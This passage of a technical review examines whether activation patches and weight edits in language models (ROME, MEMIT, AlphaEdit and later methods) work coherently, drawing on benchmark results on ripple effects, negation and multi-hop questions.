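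| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both natural B states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits changed the class from B to A, so a test of the output alone would count both as successes. But the first worked through unit 3, which no natural input activates. When the researchers moved the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states, the network no longer assigned it to class A. They take this as confirmation that the divergence from natural states caused the change in class. This check is hard to interpret, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two natural class A states, which the network doesn't itself assign to class A.

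A hidden pathway can also affect behaviour in only some contexts. The team added a third class, C, and a number representing the context. After the first edit, the network still answered A when this number was below 0.75 but switched to C above it. Without the edit, it never chose C when the number was below 1. A researcher who tested only low values would conclude the edit was safe. Nobody can test every context, so a set of questions about the Eiffel Tower could miss the same kind of failure.

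To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training objective. For each swap, they work out which values the variables should have afterwards, find natural states with those values, and average them. The extra term penalises an edited state for being far from this average:

extra loss = ½ × (squared distance) − ½ × (cosine similarity)

On Alpaca's price task, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version applied only to the relevant subspaces reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99 percent with or without it. Subspaces trained this way also worked better on classes they hadn't been trained on, which is the best evidence that divergence matters in practice. Manifold steering has a similar aim.

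The method reduces all divergence, not just the pernicious kind, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. It also needs natural examples of the intended result. These are easy to find for a sum of 11, but no ordinary prompt places Paris in Japan. The method is therefore hardest to use on edits like this one, which are the ones we most want to test for coherence.

### What to check in a reported success

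Researchers can test for most of these problems with experiments on the same model.

| Check | Result that should raise doubts |
|---|---|
| Patch the whole state at the same place | The learned part has a much larger effect, or the whole state has none |
| Remove the part of the edit that later layers can't use | The effect disappears |
| Use new names, facts and wordings | The edit works only on material like its training examples |
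| Repeat the search on a network with random weights | It succeeds nearly as often |
| Copy from prompts that shouldn't change the variable | The answer moves just as much |
| Compare the edited states with natural ones, and vary the context | The states are far apart, or the effect changes with the context |

The first check needs only a few extra runs per pair of prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend patching the place together with another part of the sentence, in case the model needs both, and reporting how much of the effect remains with attention held fixed. The disputes over disconnected parts and whole-state patching show why a doubtful result on one check isn't conclusive.

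Among the earlier results, these checks matter most for directions that DAS trained on the target answers. In the Othello experiments, the probes learned their directions from the board and not from the legal moves, so training couldn't have selected directions for a large effect on the moves. The Jacobian lens doesn't fit its directions to the test questions either. The patch from 6 + 8 to February succeeded with subspaces trained within each task, so it was a real test of transfer between tasks. All of these edits could still produce unnatural states, and the Othello experiments did so deliberately with boards that no game can reach.

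Prompts that shouldn't change the variable are an especially useful control. Quirke (2026) found this in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, which studied attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, switching off five heads badly damaged the model's ability to add and subtract times but harmed other tasks much less. A probe could read task information from the heads. After switching off the most important head, Quirke restored its original activity while the model processed the prompt, which repaired 82 percent of the damage. By the usual standards, the head appeared to carry the requested operation.

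Quirke then copied the head's activity from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the original raised it by more, 1.338. The patch had therefore moved something general about the prompt, not the operation. None of the heads that Quirke tested with the full set of controls transferred a computation cleanly, though these tests covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method recovered known transferable states in some other settings, but in a small network trained for the purpose it found one in only one of three training runs. Other components may therefore carry the operation in a transferable form.

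## Do edits to a model's weights reach what the edited fact implies?

An activation edit lasts for one run, so a developer who wants to correct an outdated fact for every user has to change the weights. Current methods can make a model state the new fact almost every time it is asked directly. The edited model is much less reliable on questions whose answers depend on that fact, and it often gets other facts about the same subject wrong.

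In most of these methods, researchers look for the part of the network that recalls a fact, then change the weights there. This approach is called locate-then-edit. The best-known example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

### Locating a fact by causal tracing

To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng's team used causal tracing. This is a form of activation patching in which researchers damage a run with noise and then repair one state at a time. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where GPT-2 XL should predict "Seattle", it works as follows:

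1. Run the model on the prompt and store every state.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vectors of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer identify the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the state at one token and one layer to its stored value. Let the later layers run as usual.
4. Measure how much of the probability returns:

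indirect effect = P(Seattle in the noisy run with one state restored) − P(Seattle in the noisy run)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the answer to the end of the prompt.

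### Writing a new fact into one matrix

ROME edits the second of the two matrices in one of these MLPs. The first matrix produces the activations of the MLP's neurons, and the second, *W*, turns them into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat the whole list of activations as a key *k* and the resulting vector as a value *v*, so that *Wk* ≈ *v* for every subject the model knows. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME needs a new pair, *k*₁ and *v*₁:

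1. For *k*₁, run the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "The Eiffel Tower", and average the activations at the last token of the name.
2. For *v*₁, search by gradient descent for a vector that would make the model answer "Rome" if the MLP produced it at that token. A second term in the search penalises changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower.
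3. Change *W* so that it turns *k*₁ into *v*₁, with as little change as possible for other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁)(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁)

The matrix *C* describes which neurons tend to be active together, estimated from Wikipedia text. The update has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. For any other key *k*, the edited matrix gives

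*Ŵk* = *Wk* + *s*(*v*₁ − *Wk*₁), where *s* = (*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k* ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁)

If *k* is the tower's own key, *s* is 1 and the output is exactly *v*₁. If *s* is 0, the output does not change. In a made-up case with two neurons, where *C* is the identity matrix and *k*₁ is (1, 0), a subject with the key (0.2, 0.9) receives a fifth of the change, even if it is unrelated to the tower. A question about the tallest structure in Paris might produce no key that resembles the tower's, and then the edit would not affect the answer.

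ROME did very well on the usual tests. Meng's team built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, and counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL, this happened for 100 percent of edited prompts and 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should leave alone, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4 percent of cases, down from 78.1 percent before the edit. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it gave the same field as before for Robert Millikan, another physicist.

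However, the paraphrases all name the subject. In the early GPT-2 tests of the Eiffel Tower edit described near the start, the model placed the tower in Rome only when the prompt contained its name. In the same tests, an edit to where cheese comes from did not change the answer for the French word "fromage", but sometimes did for particular cheeses. Meng and colleagues say that ROME's edits work in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

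Two later methods address the number of edits and their side effects. MEMIT, from the same group, spreads the change over several layers and fits many facts at once, which makes thousands of edits possible. *AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a constraint to protect existing knowledge. If the columns of *K*₀ are keys for a sample of facts to preserve, it allows only changes Δ for which Δ*K*₀ = 0, so that

(*W* + Δ)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

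The edited matrix then gives the same output as before for every key in the sample, but not necessarily for other keys. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B succeeded on 99.3 percent of edited prompts and 93.4 percent of paraphrases, but the score for similar subjects fell from 89.5 to 69.0 percent. Results stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000, and AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven across newer model families.

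### Six kinds of consequence

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard test of whether an edit spreads in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits according to the abstract, but the breakdown adds up to 4,000. Half insert recent real facts, and the rest insert false facts about random or popular entities. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average, which fall under six criteria. The examples below use an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

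| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name |
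| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Even this careful design involves choices about which world the edit describes. If the two men are full brothers, they have the same mother, so one man's mother would have to change. The last row assumes that Prince's mother stays the same.

Cohen's team scored only successful edits, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit. The table shows GPT-2 XL's accuracy, in percent, on four of the criteria. MEND, the first method, trains a second network to compute the weight changes.

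| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

No method reached 40 percent on any of them. Averages over all six criteria were higher, between 38 and 66 percent across models, partly because accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8 percent in every setting. Popular entities were especially hard to edit coherently. When ROME edited the model GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8 percent for random entities and 5.5 percent for popular ones, which have many more connected facts.

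The best method left the weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", and asked the same questions. For popular entities in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this method's accuracy on logical generalisation was 57.2 percent, compared with 22.0 percent for ROME. On relation specificity, it was 78.0 percent, compared with ROME's 20.6 percent. The unedited model could therefore work out many of the consequences when the prompt stated the fact, so ROME's low scores can't all be due to weak reasoning. The comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because "Imagine that" is an instruction to reason about a hypothetical case, which the edited model doesn't get.

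In a sample of 200 cases where ROME failed in LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5 percent, avoided answering in 45 percent (for example by writing "unknown"), and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5 percent. So the edits often disrupted the old answers to these related questions without supplying the right new ones.

Scoring only successful edits makes methods hard to compare, because each is scored on different facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a run of RippleEdits in which 18 to 99 of 100 edits qualified for scoring, depending on the model and method. A method that works only on the 18 easiest facts could look more coherent than one that works on 99. The benchmark also covers only facts within two steps of the edit, and *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports that edits can disturb facts in unrelated subject areas.

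### If a cobra were a dog

The right answers are clearer when an edit changes the category something belongs to. If a cobra is a kind of dog, it should bark. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) made 976 such edits to Llama-2 7B. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about properties that differ between the old and new categories, and about properties the two share. They also gave the task to 19 people and told them to imagine the same changes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

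| | Unedited | ROME | Fact in the prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | 3 | 78 | 100 | Not tested |
| Properties that should change | 14 | 43 | 47 | 86 |
| Properties that should stay | 78 | 76 | 91 | 91 |

Ordinary fine-tuning got the new category right 98 percent of the time but scored only 23 percent on the properties that should change with it, where random guessing would score about 25 percent. The model had therefore learned the new category but almost nothing that follows from it. ROME did better on these properties, even though some of its edits had failed to change the category.

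Stating the fact in the prompt worked only slightly better than ROME here, unlike on RippleEdits. Llama-2 7B evidently had trouble with these inferences even with the premise in its prompt. ROME scored 43 points below people but 4 points below the same model given the fact in a prompt, so the gap with people overstates the fault in the editing method.

### Do newer editors and models do better?

Both benchmarks were introduced with tests on models that are now old, but the problem persists in somewhat newer ones. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several editors on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They first checked whether a model would keep giving the edited fact itself, then used MQuAKE, a 2023 benchmark of questions that chain an edited fact with others over two to four hops.

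Edits often didn't reach what the edited fact implies. A model edited with AlphaEdit might first say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then correct itself to Paris. A test that checks only the first answer would count this as a success. Researchers asked each question directly and also in a form that mentioned both the old and new answers and invited the model to say more about the subject. Models contradicted themselves in response to at least one of these forms for nearly 30 percent of AlphaEdit's edits, and for up to 47.3 percent with AdaLoRA, a fine-tuning method.

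Li's group argue that edits fail because they insert isolated facts, whatever the method. When they made unedited models begin their answer with the new fact, Qwen went on to contradict it 95.6 percent of the time. But an unedited model would be expected to correct a false statement, so this shows only what happens when the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Their finding that an explanation helps is more useful. Qwen's rate fell to 6.6 percent when the prompt said how the change had come about, for example that Paris had dismantled the Eiffel Tower and sent it to Rome under a diplomatic agreement. This explanation also makes clear that the tower moved, while the edit alone leaves open whether it had always been in Rome.

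The paper's own method, CODE, trains the model to give the same answers without the story as it would have given with it. This reduced self-contradiction to as little as 1.8 percent, and the trained models answered up to 75.3 percent of two-hop questions correctly. The best multi-hop score in any setting was 83.5 percent. Edits to the weights can therefore reach many of a fact's consequences, although CODE makes these edits through further training on written reasoning, rather than by calculating a change to one matrix.

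Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer editors on RippleEdits in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. The table gives their results for GPT-J, a 2021 model, in percent.

| Method | Facts that should change and became correct | Facts that should stay and became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
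| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |

GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to spread an edit, was the only method that changed noticeably more of the facts that should change than of those that should not. The columns aren't exact opposites, because any wrong answer counts as damage, whereas a fact that should change has only one right answer. Still, AlphaEdit damaged more of the facts it should have preserved than ROME did, despite its guarantee. These rates are much worse than CounterFact's, probably because CounterFact tests other subjects, while many questions here are about the edited subject, whose key the edit is meant to change. Huang and colleagues' method, which accounts for both kinds of fact before changing the weights, improved the benchmark's scores by at least 7 percent.

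### The same answer to a statement and its negation

A simpler test uses negation instead of a chain of facts. If an edit makes English the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the model shouldn't complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tried this with nine editing methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also tried the reverse, editing in the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English and then asking what it is. The table shows how often Llama produced the target word, such as "English", after editing with AlphaEdit. The rate should be high only in the first column.

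| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| ZsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

The last column is the clearest evidence. The model originally output "French", but after an edit stating that the answer was not English, it usually output "English". The edit had linked the name to the word "English", and the "not" between them had largely no effect. The middle column is a little harder to interpret because "is not English" was true before the edit, so the model might have completed the sentence that way without it. That is unlikely to account for rates as high as 87.5 percent, but testing unedited models on the same prompts would show how much the edit added.

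Liu and colleagues say every method collapses on negated questions in all four datasets, but Wiki-CounterFact is an exception. On that dataset, all nine methods produced the target after "is not" less than 10 percent of the time in Llama and less than 15 percent in Qwen. Their success on ordinary questions was also lower than on the other datasets.

They then prompted the edited models to label the new fact true or false. After MEMIT's edits, Qwen produced the right word for 93.4 percent of the Multi-CounterFact prompts but labelled the same facts true only 37.3 percent of the time. For MQuAKE, the figures were 69.9 and 14.9 percent. The right label was always "true", so a model that always answered "true" would have scored 100 percent. Most other combinations of method and dataset showed a similar drop. Each model had received 2,000 edits, so some of the failures may reflect accumulated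 damage rather than a flaw in any single edit.

### Consequences from automatically mined rules

People wrote the rules for RippleEdits by hand, which limits how many subjects a benchmark can cover. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues automated this step in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026). They collected facts from the public database DBpedia, used a program to find regularities among them, and had a language model turn those regularities into multi-step questions. They report a gap of up to 24 points between scores on edited facts and scores on their consequences.

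That figure comes from fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, which scored 24.6 on edited facts and 0.5 on implied ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures word overlap with the right answer. With ROME, the same model scored 10.2 and 6.1. When a method gets so few edits right, a low score on their consequences is weak evidence of whether edits spread. A third method, Knowledge Neurons, scored higher on implied facts (14.3) than on the edits (1.3) in GPT-2 XL. The model was more likely answering questions whose answers the edit hadn't changed, since the method almost never made the edit and so could hardly spread it. The researchers, however, take the result as a sign that the method generalises well.

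The rules are also doubtful. In the main example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian. Under the benchmark's rules, her husband's nationality should change too, because spouses usually share one. But this pattern has many exceptions, so it would be sensible for a model to leave his nationality unchanged. The study supports the broader finding only weakly, though generating tests automatically would be useful with stricter rules and newer models.

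### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

Causal tracing pointed to the middle MLPs at the end of the subject's name, and ROME's edits worked best there on average. This seemed to confirm the explanation behind ROME, but as the last section described, a successful weight edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact. In 2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Hase, Bansal and colleagues, tested the connection between tracing results and edit success one fact at a time.

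They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and traced each one. For many, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then edited each fact at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) ÷ (1 − P(new answer) before)

If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best where tracing locates that fact. The tracing effect and the rewrite score should then be positively correlated, but at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation was −0.13. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

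ROME averaged above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues found more variation when they repeated the test with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of that variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the researchers added the same noise to the subject during editing as during tracing, a task with little practical use.

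Their suggested explanation is that every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing may therefore correctly locate a fact and still be a poor guide to which weights to change. Researchers also can't confirm where a fact is stored by editing it there, because the edit might have worked just as well elsewhere. Tracing did help with broader choices, such as editing at the end of the subject's name.

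Hase's team measured success on the edited prompt, on paraphrases that keep the subject's name, and on similar subjects, but not on whether the model uses the new fact to answer other questions. An edit that overrides a stored fact could pass all three tests while the model still retrieves the original fact when a question leads to it by another route. Editing at the traced layer might still carry over better to what the fact implies, even though it does no better on the fact itself. Their experiments don't test this, but comparing RippleEdits scores for edits made at different layers would.

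## Why do edits fail to spread?

ROME can make GPT-J state a new fact by editing almost any of its layers. The choice of layer matters far more when the model has to use that fact to infer another, because GPT-J retrieves the two facts behind a two-hop question at different depths. The same edit can therefore work for one question but fail for another. This difference in depth explains many of the failures, but not all.

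### A two-hop question, layer by layer

Take the prompt "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". Mathews was an American baseball player, so the bridge entity is the United States and the answer is Washington, D.C. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, traced questions of this kind through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into a second prompt, where the model writes a description of whatever the state represents. On questions the model answered correctly, the average order was:

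1. At about layer 6, the last "of" in the description of the country represents the United States.
2. At about layer 13, the United States also appears at "is", the last token.
3. At about layer 14, the relation "capital" appears there too.
4. At about layer 19, the answer appears.

Each piece showed up in only 57 to 68 percent of the questions, so this route is typical, but the researchers didn't see it every time. They also checked that the model uses what it represents at the last token. For example, in a question about the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country, replacing the bridge entity, France, with China should change the answer to the renminbi. Swapping the bridge entity worked 85 percent of the time in Llama and 97 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Swapping the relation worked about 56 percent of the time.

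Unedited models often fail on two-hop questions even when they know both facts. In the hardest group, Llama failed with every tested route to the bridge entity, which links the two facts. The bridge entity reached the last token in only 18 percent of these cases, and on average not until layer 21, which leaves few layers for looking up the second fact. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had proposed this explanation in *Hopping Too Late*. They tested it by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, giving the model more layers to work with. This could correct up to 66 percent of the wrong answers when the best pair of layers was chosen for each question.

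### An edit in the wrong layer

Suppose a developer uses ROME to edit layer 5 so that the model gives Chicago as the capital of the United States. The edit takes effect when the MLP in that layer receives the key for "United States", as it does when the prompt names the country. The Mathews question doesn't name the country, and the model usually hasn't identified it by layer 5. Later layers look up the capital using weights that the edit didn't change, so the model still answers Washington.

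If the edit instead makes Mathews British, layer 5 is early enough, because the prompt does contain his name. An edit can also come too late. The model may already have looked up the American capital by the time the edit supplies "United Kingdom".

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying ROME at different depths in GPT-J. The table shows accuracy in percent. The direct questions ask for the edited fact in new words.

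| Edited layers | Two-hop, edited fact comes first | Two-hop, edited fact comes second | Direct, first fact | Direct, second fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 92.5 | 79.7 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 89.6 | 72.1 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 72.5 | 52.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 31.7 | 28.1 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 97.5 | 91.6 |

When only one layer is edited, edits to early layers work better for the first fact in a two-hop question and edits to late layers work better for the second, as the timing account predicts. The raw scores understate the second effect because late edits also do badly on direct questions. In later layers, the key for a subject depends more on the wording of the prompt, so a new wording is less likely to trigger the edit. Dividing two-hop accuracy by direct accuracy gives 5 percent for second-fact edits at layer 5 and 36 percent at layer 20.

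Yao and colleagues found the same contrast between two methods in Llama. ROME, which edits an early layer, scored 16.7 percent when the edited fact came first and 7.8 percent when it came second. WISE, which adds new weights in a late layer, scored 49.9 and 67.4 percent.

Even when the first fact was edited in the right place, at layer 5, the model gave the right answer only 28.3 percent of the time, so timing can't be the whole problem. One reason is that the model sometimes gives the edited answer instead of the final one. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, a model asked which country the tallest building is in may say "Eiffel Tower". In a separate count for layer-5 edits, the number of correct answers rose from 85 to 121 when He and colleagues removed the edited answer from the model's candidates.

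The circuit study *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, April 2026) suggests why tracing a fact with a direct question can miss what a two-hop question needs. It estimated how much each connection in GPT-2 Large contributes to an answer. For a chain from the game Crysis 2 to its developer, Crytek, and then to "English", it compared the connections behind the whole chain with those behind the step from Crytek to English. The whole chain used extra components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Across 100 chains, the attention heads that mattered most for the intermediate entity, such as Crytek, tended to come before those that mattered most for the final answer.

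### Longer questions don't follow the same order

When a question has more hops, the answer can appear at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops. On two-hop questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared at the subject's last token at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer appeared at the end of the prompt at layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

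They conclude that early layers recall many associated facts at once, and that later attention layers select among them. The early answer may be little more than a guess based on association, and the model may not use it. But an editing method that assumes the model recalls one fact at each stage, in order, will probably do worse on longer chains.

### Four ways to put the fact where the model needs it

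The simplest remedy is redundant editing, whose results are in the last row of He's table. The researchers computed a separate ROME edit for each of six layers and installed all six. Average two-hop accuracy rose from 16.1 to 31.6 percent, with the entire gain coming from questions in which the edited fact came second. Each edit was already strong enough to work alone, so together they overwhelmed other information. On CounterFact, the share of similar subjects for which the model still gave the true answer a higher probability than the edited one fell from 76.3 to 17.0 percent, and the generated text became much more repetitive. The repetition is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the method maintains language quality.

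CaKE fine-tunes all layers instead of selecting which ones to edit. For each edit, another language model writes training exercises that require the new fact at different stages. If the new fact is that a person has become a Japanese citizen, for example, one exercise describes a book that discusses Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model must give the page that covers that person's country. On MQuAKE, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 57.3 percent accuracy with CaKE, compared with 27.6 percent with fine-tuning on the fact alone and 17.6 percent with ROME.

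Zhao's group instead fine-tune only the components in the circuit they have traced. In a test on 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, this scored 67.7 percent on multi-hop questions, compared with 39.3 percent for training every component, 26.0 percent for training only the MLPs, and 15.1 percent for training a random set of components of the same size. This is good evidence that the circuit matters. But the researchers trace it with a prompt that chains together the original facts in each case, so the method uses information about which inference to repair. A developer correcting a fact wouldn't have that information for every question users will ask.

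*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) chooses which layers to edit by attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the answer. It distinguishes query neurons, which respond to the bridge entity, from the value neurons they activate, which add information about the answer, and edits the layers where each kind matters most. Leaving out the three most important query layers reduced GPT-J's average accuracy by 16.5 percent relative to full ACE, and leaving out the two most important value layers reduced it by 26.9 percent.

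ACE averaged 46.5 percent on GPT-J and 58.2 percent on Qwen3-8B, but when a chain contained only one edited fact, the older method MEMIT did better on GPT-J (64.3 against 45.3 percent). The experiments also used worked examples and chain-of-thought prompts, which can let a model write down the bridge entity before answering and so avoid the timing problem. The paper places GPT-J's value layers at 28 to 30, but the model has only 28 layers, so the paper's map of the circuit needs checking.

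| Remedy | Model | Multi-hop accuracy with ROME | With the remedy | Reported effect on other knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six edited layers | GPT-J | 16.1% | 31.6% | Similar subjects: 76.3% to 17.0% |
| CaKE | Llama-3-8B | 17.6% | 57.3% | MMLU exam: 63.8% to 63.0% |
| Circuit-based editing | GPT-J | 23.2% | 59.3% | MMLU exam: a shift of 0.1 |
| ACE | GPT-J | 35.0% | 46.5% | Specificity: 79.2%, against 66.8% for ROME |

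We can't rank the remedies from this table because the studies used different questions and prompts, which made ROME's score on GPT-J vary from 16.1 to 35.0 percent. The measures of side effects aren't comparable either. After an edit, a model could fail to give the correct citizenship for everyone near the edited person without any drop in its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

### A fact the model can say but not use

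Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that much of the apparent progress comes from easy questions. If the edited fact comes last in the chain, the answer is the word that fine-tuning taught the model to say. This was true of 241 of the 300 two-hop cases for Qwen2.5-7B, and plain fine-tuning got such questions right 81 to 89 percent of the time. Harder questions require the model to use the edited answer to find another fact. For example, after an edit that says gelato comes from Portugal, the model is asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated. On 213 questions like this, CaKE scored between 27 and 34 percent across three models, no better than plain fine-tuning. Both methods answered "Rome" instead of "Lisbon" in the gelato example.

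According to Shi, fine-tuning teaches the model which word to output, but the second lookup needs a representation of the entity. At the end of a phrase such as "the country where gelato originated", the model's state should be roughly the same as its state after processing "Portugal". In Qwen2.5-7B, the distance between these two states at layer 24, relative to the size of the target state, was 0.70 before editing, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE, so the phrase still didn't represent the new entity.

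An activation-patching experiment supports this account. Shi's fine-tuned models scored between 21 and 28 percent on fill-in versions of the questions. When Shi replaced the state at the end of the phrase with the unedited model's state for the new entity, accuracy rose to about 55 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Patching in the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. The models could still do the second lookup once they had the right bridge entity.

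Shi's method, LEGIBLE, builds this into training:

loss = ordinary fine-tuning loss + 3 × (read term + keep term)

read term = |*h* − *e*|² ÷ |*e*|²

Here *h* is the edited model's state at the end of a phrase describing the new entity, and *e* is the unedited model's state after reading the entity's name in "This is about Portugal". The keep term penalises changes to the same kind of phrase for three other subjects. The method uses no multi-hop training questions. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent, and the last two columns count only facts the model answered correctly before the edit.

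| Method | Bridge questions | Same relation, other subjects | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54 | – | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30 | 42 | 83 |
| CaKE | 27 | 39 | 82 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 98 | 99 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 66 | 92 |

LEGIBLE's gain also appeared on RippleEdits, where it answered 63 percent of bridge questions and CaKE answered 31 percent. Under a stricter score that rejects answers naming the bridge or the old answer, LEGIBLE fell from 71 percent to 50, but the unedited model also fell, from 54 to 35. LEGIBLE did almost as well on the questions that didn't contain a phrase from training, which were about three quarters of the total.

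LEGIBLE still erased a third of what the model knew about other subjects with the same relation. CaKE erased 61 percent, a loss that did not show up in its MMLU score. AlphaEdit preserved nearly everything and did as well on bridge questions as the unedited model. But when only the second fact had changed, it answered 9 percent of questions correctly, compared with 82 percent for LEGIBLE. The timing account predicts this pattern for an edit in early layers.

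### Edits that follow shared weights

Timing explains why an edit doesn't reach a fact, but edits also reach facts they should leave alone. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, relate both problems to how far two facts depend on the same weights. For each fact, they calculate the gradient, a list of how much the probability of its answer would change with a small change to each weight. They then measure the angle between the two lists:

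gradient similarity = cos(*g*₁, *g*₂) = (*g*₁ · *g*₂) ÷ (|*g*₁| |*g*₂|)

If a small edit moves the weights by η*g*₁, where η is the step size, the probability of the second answer changes by about η(*g*₁ · *g*₂). If *g*₁ is (3, 4) and *g*₂ is (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, and raising the first answer's probability also raises the second's. If *g*₂ is (4, −3), the similarity is zero and the second answer's probability hardly changes. The calculation does not depend on whether one fact implies the other.

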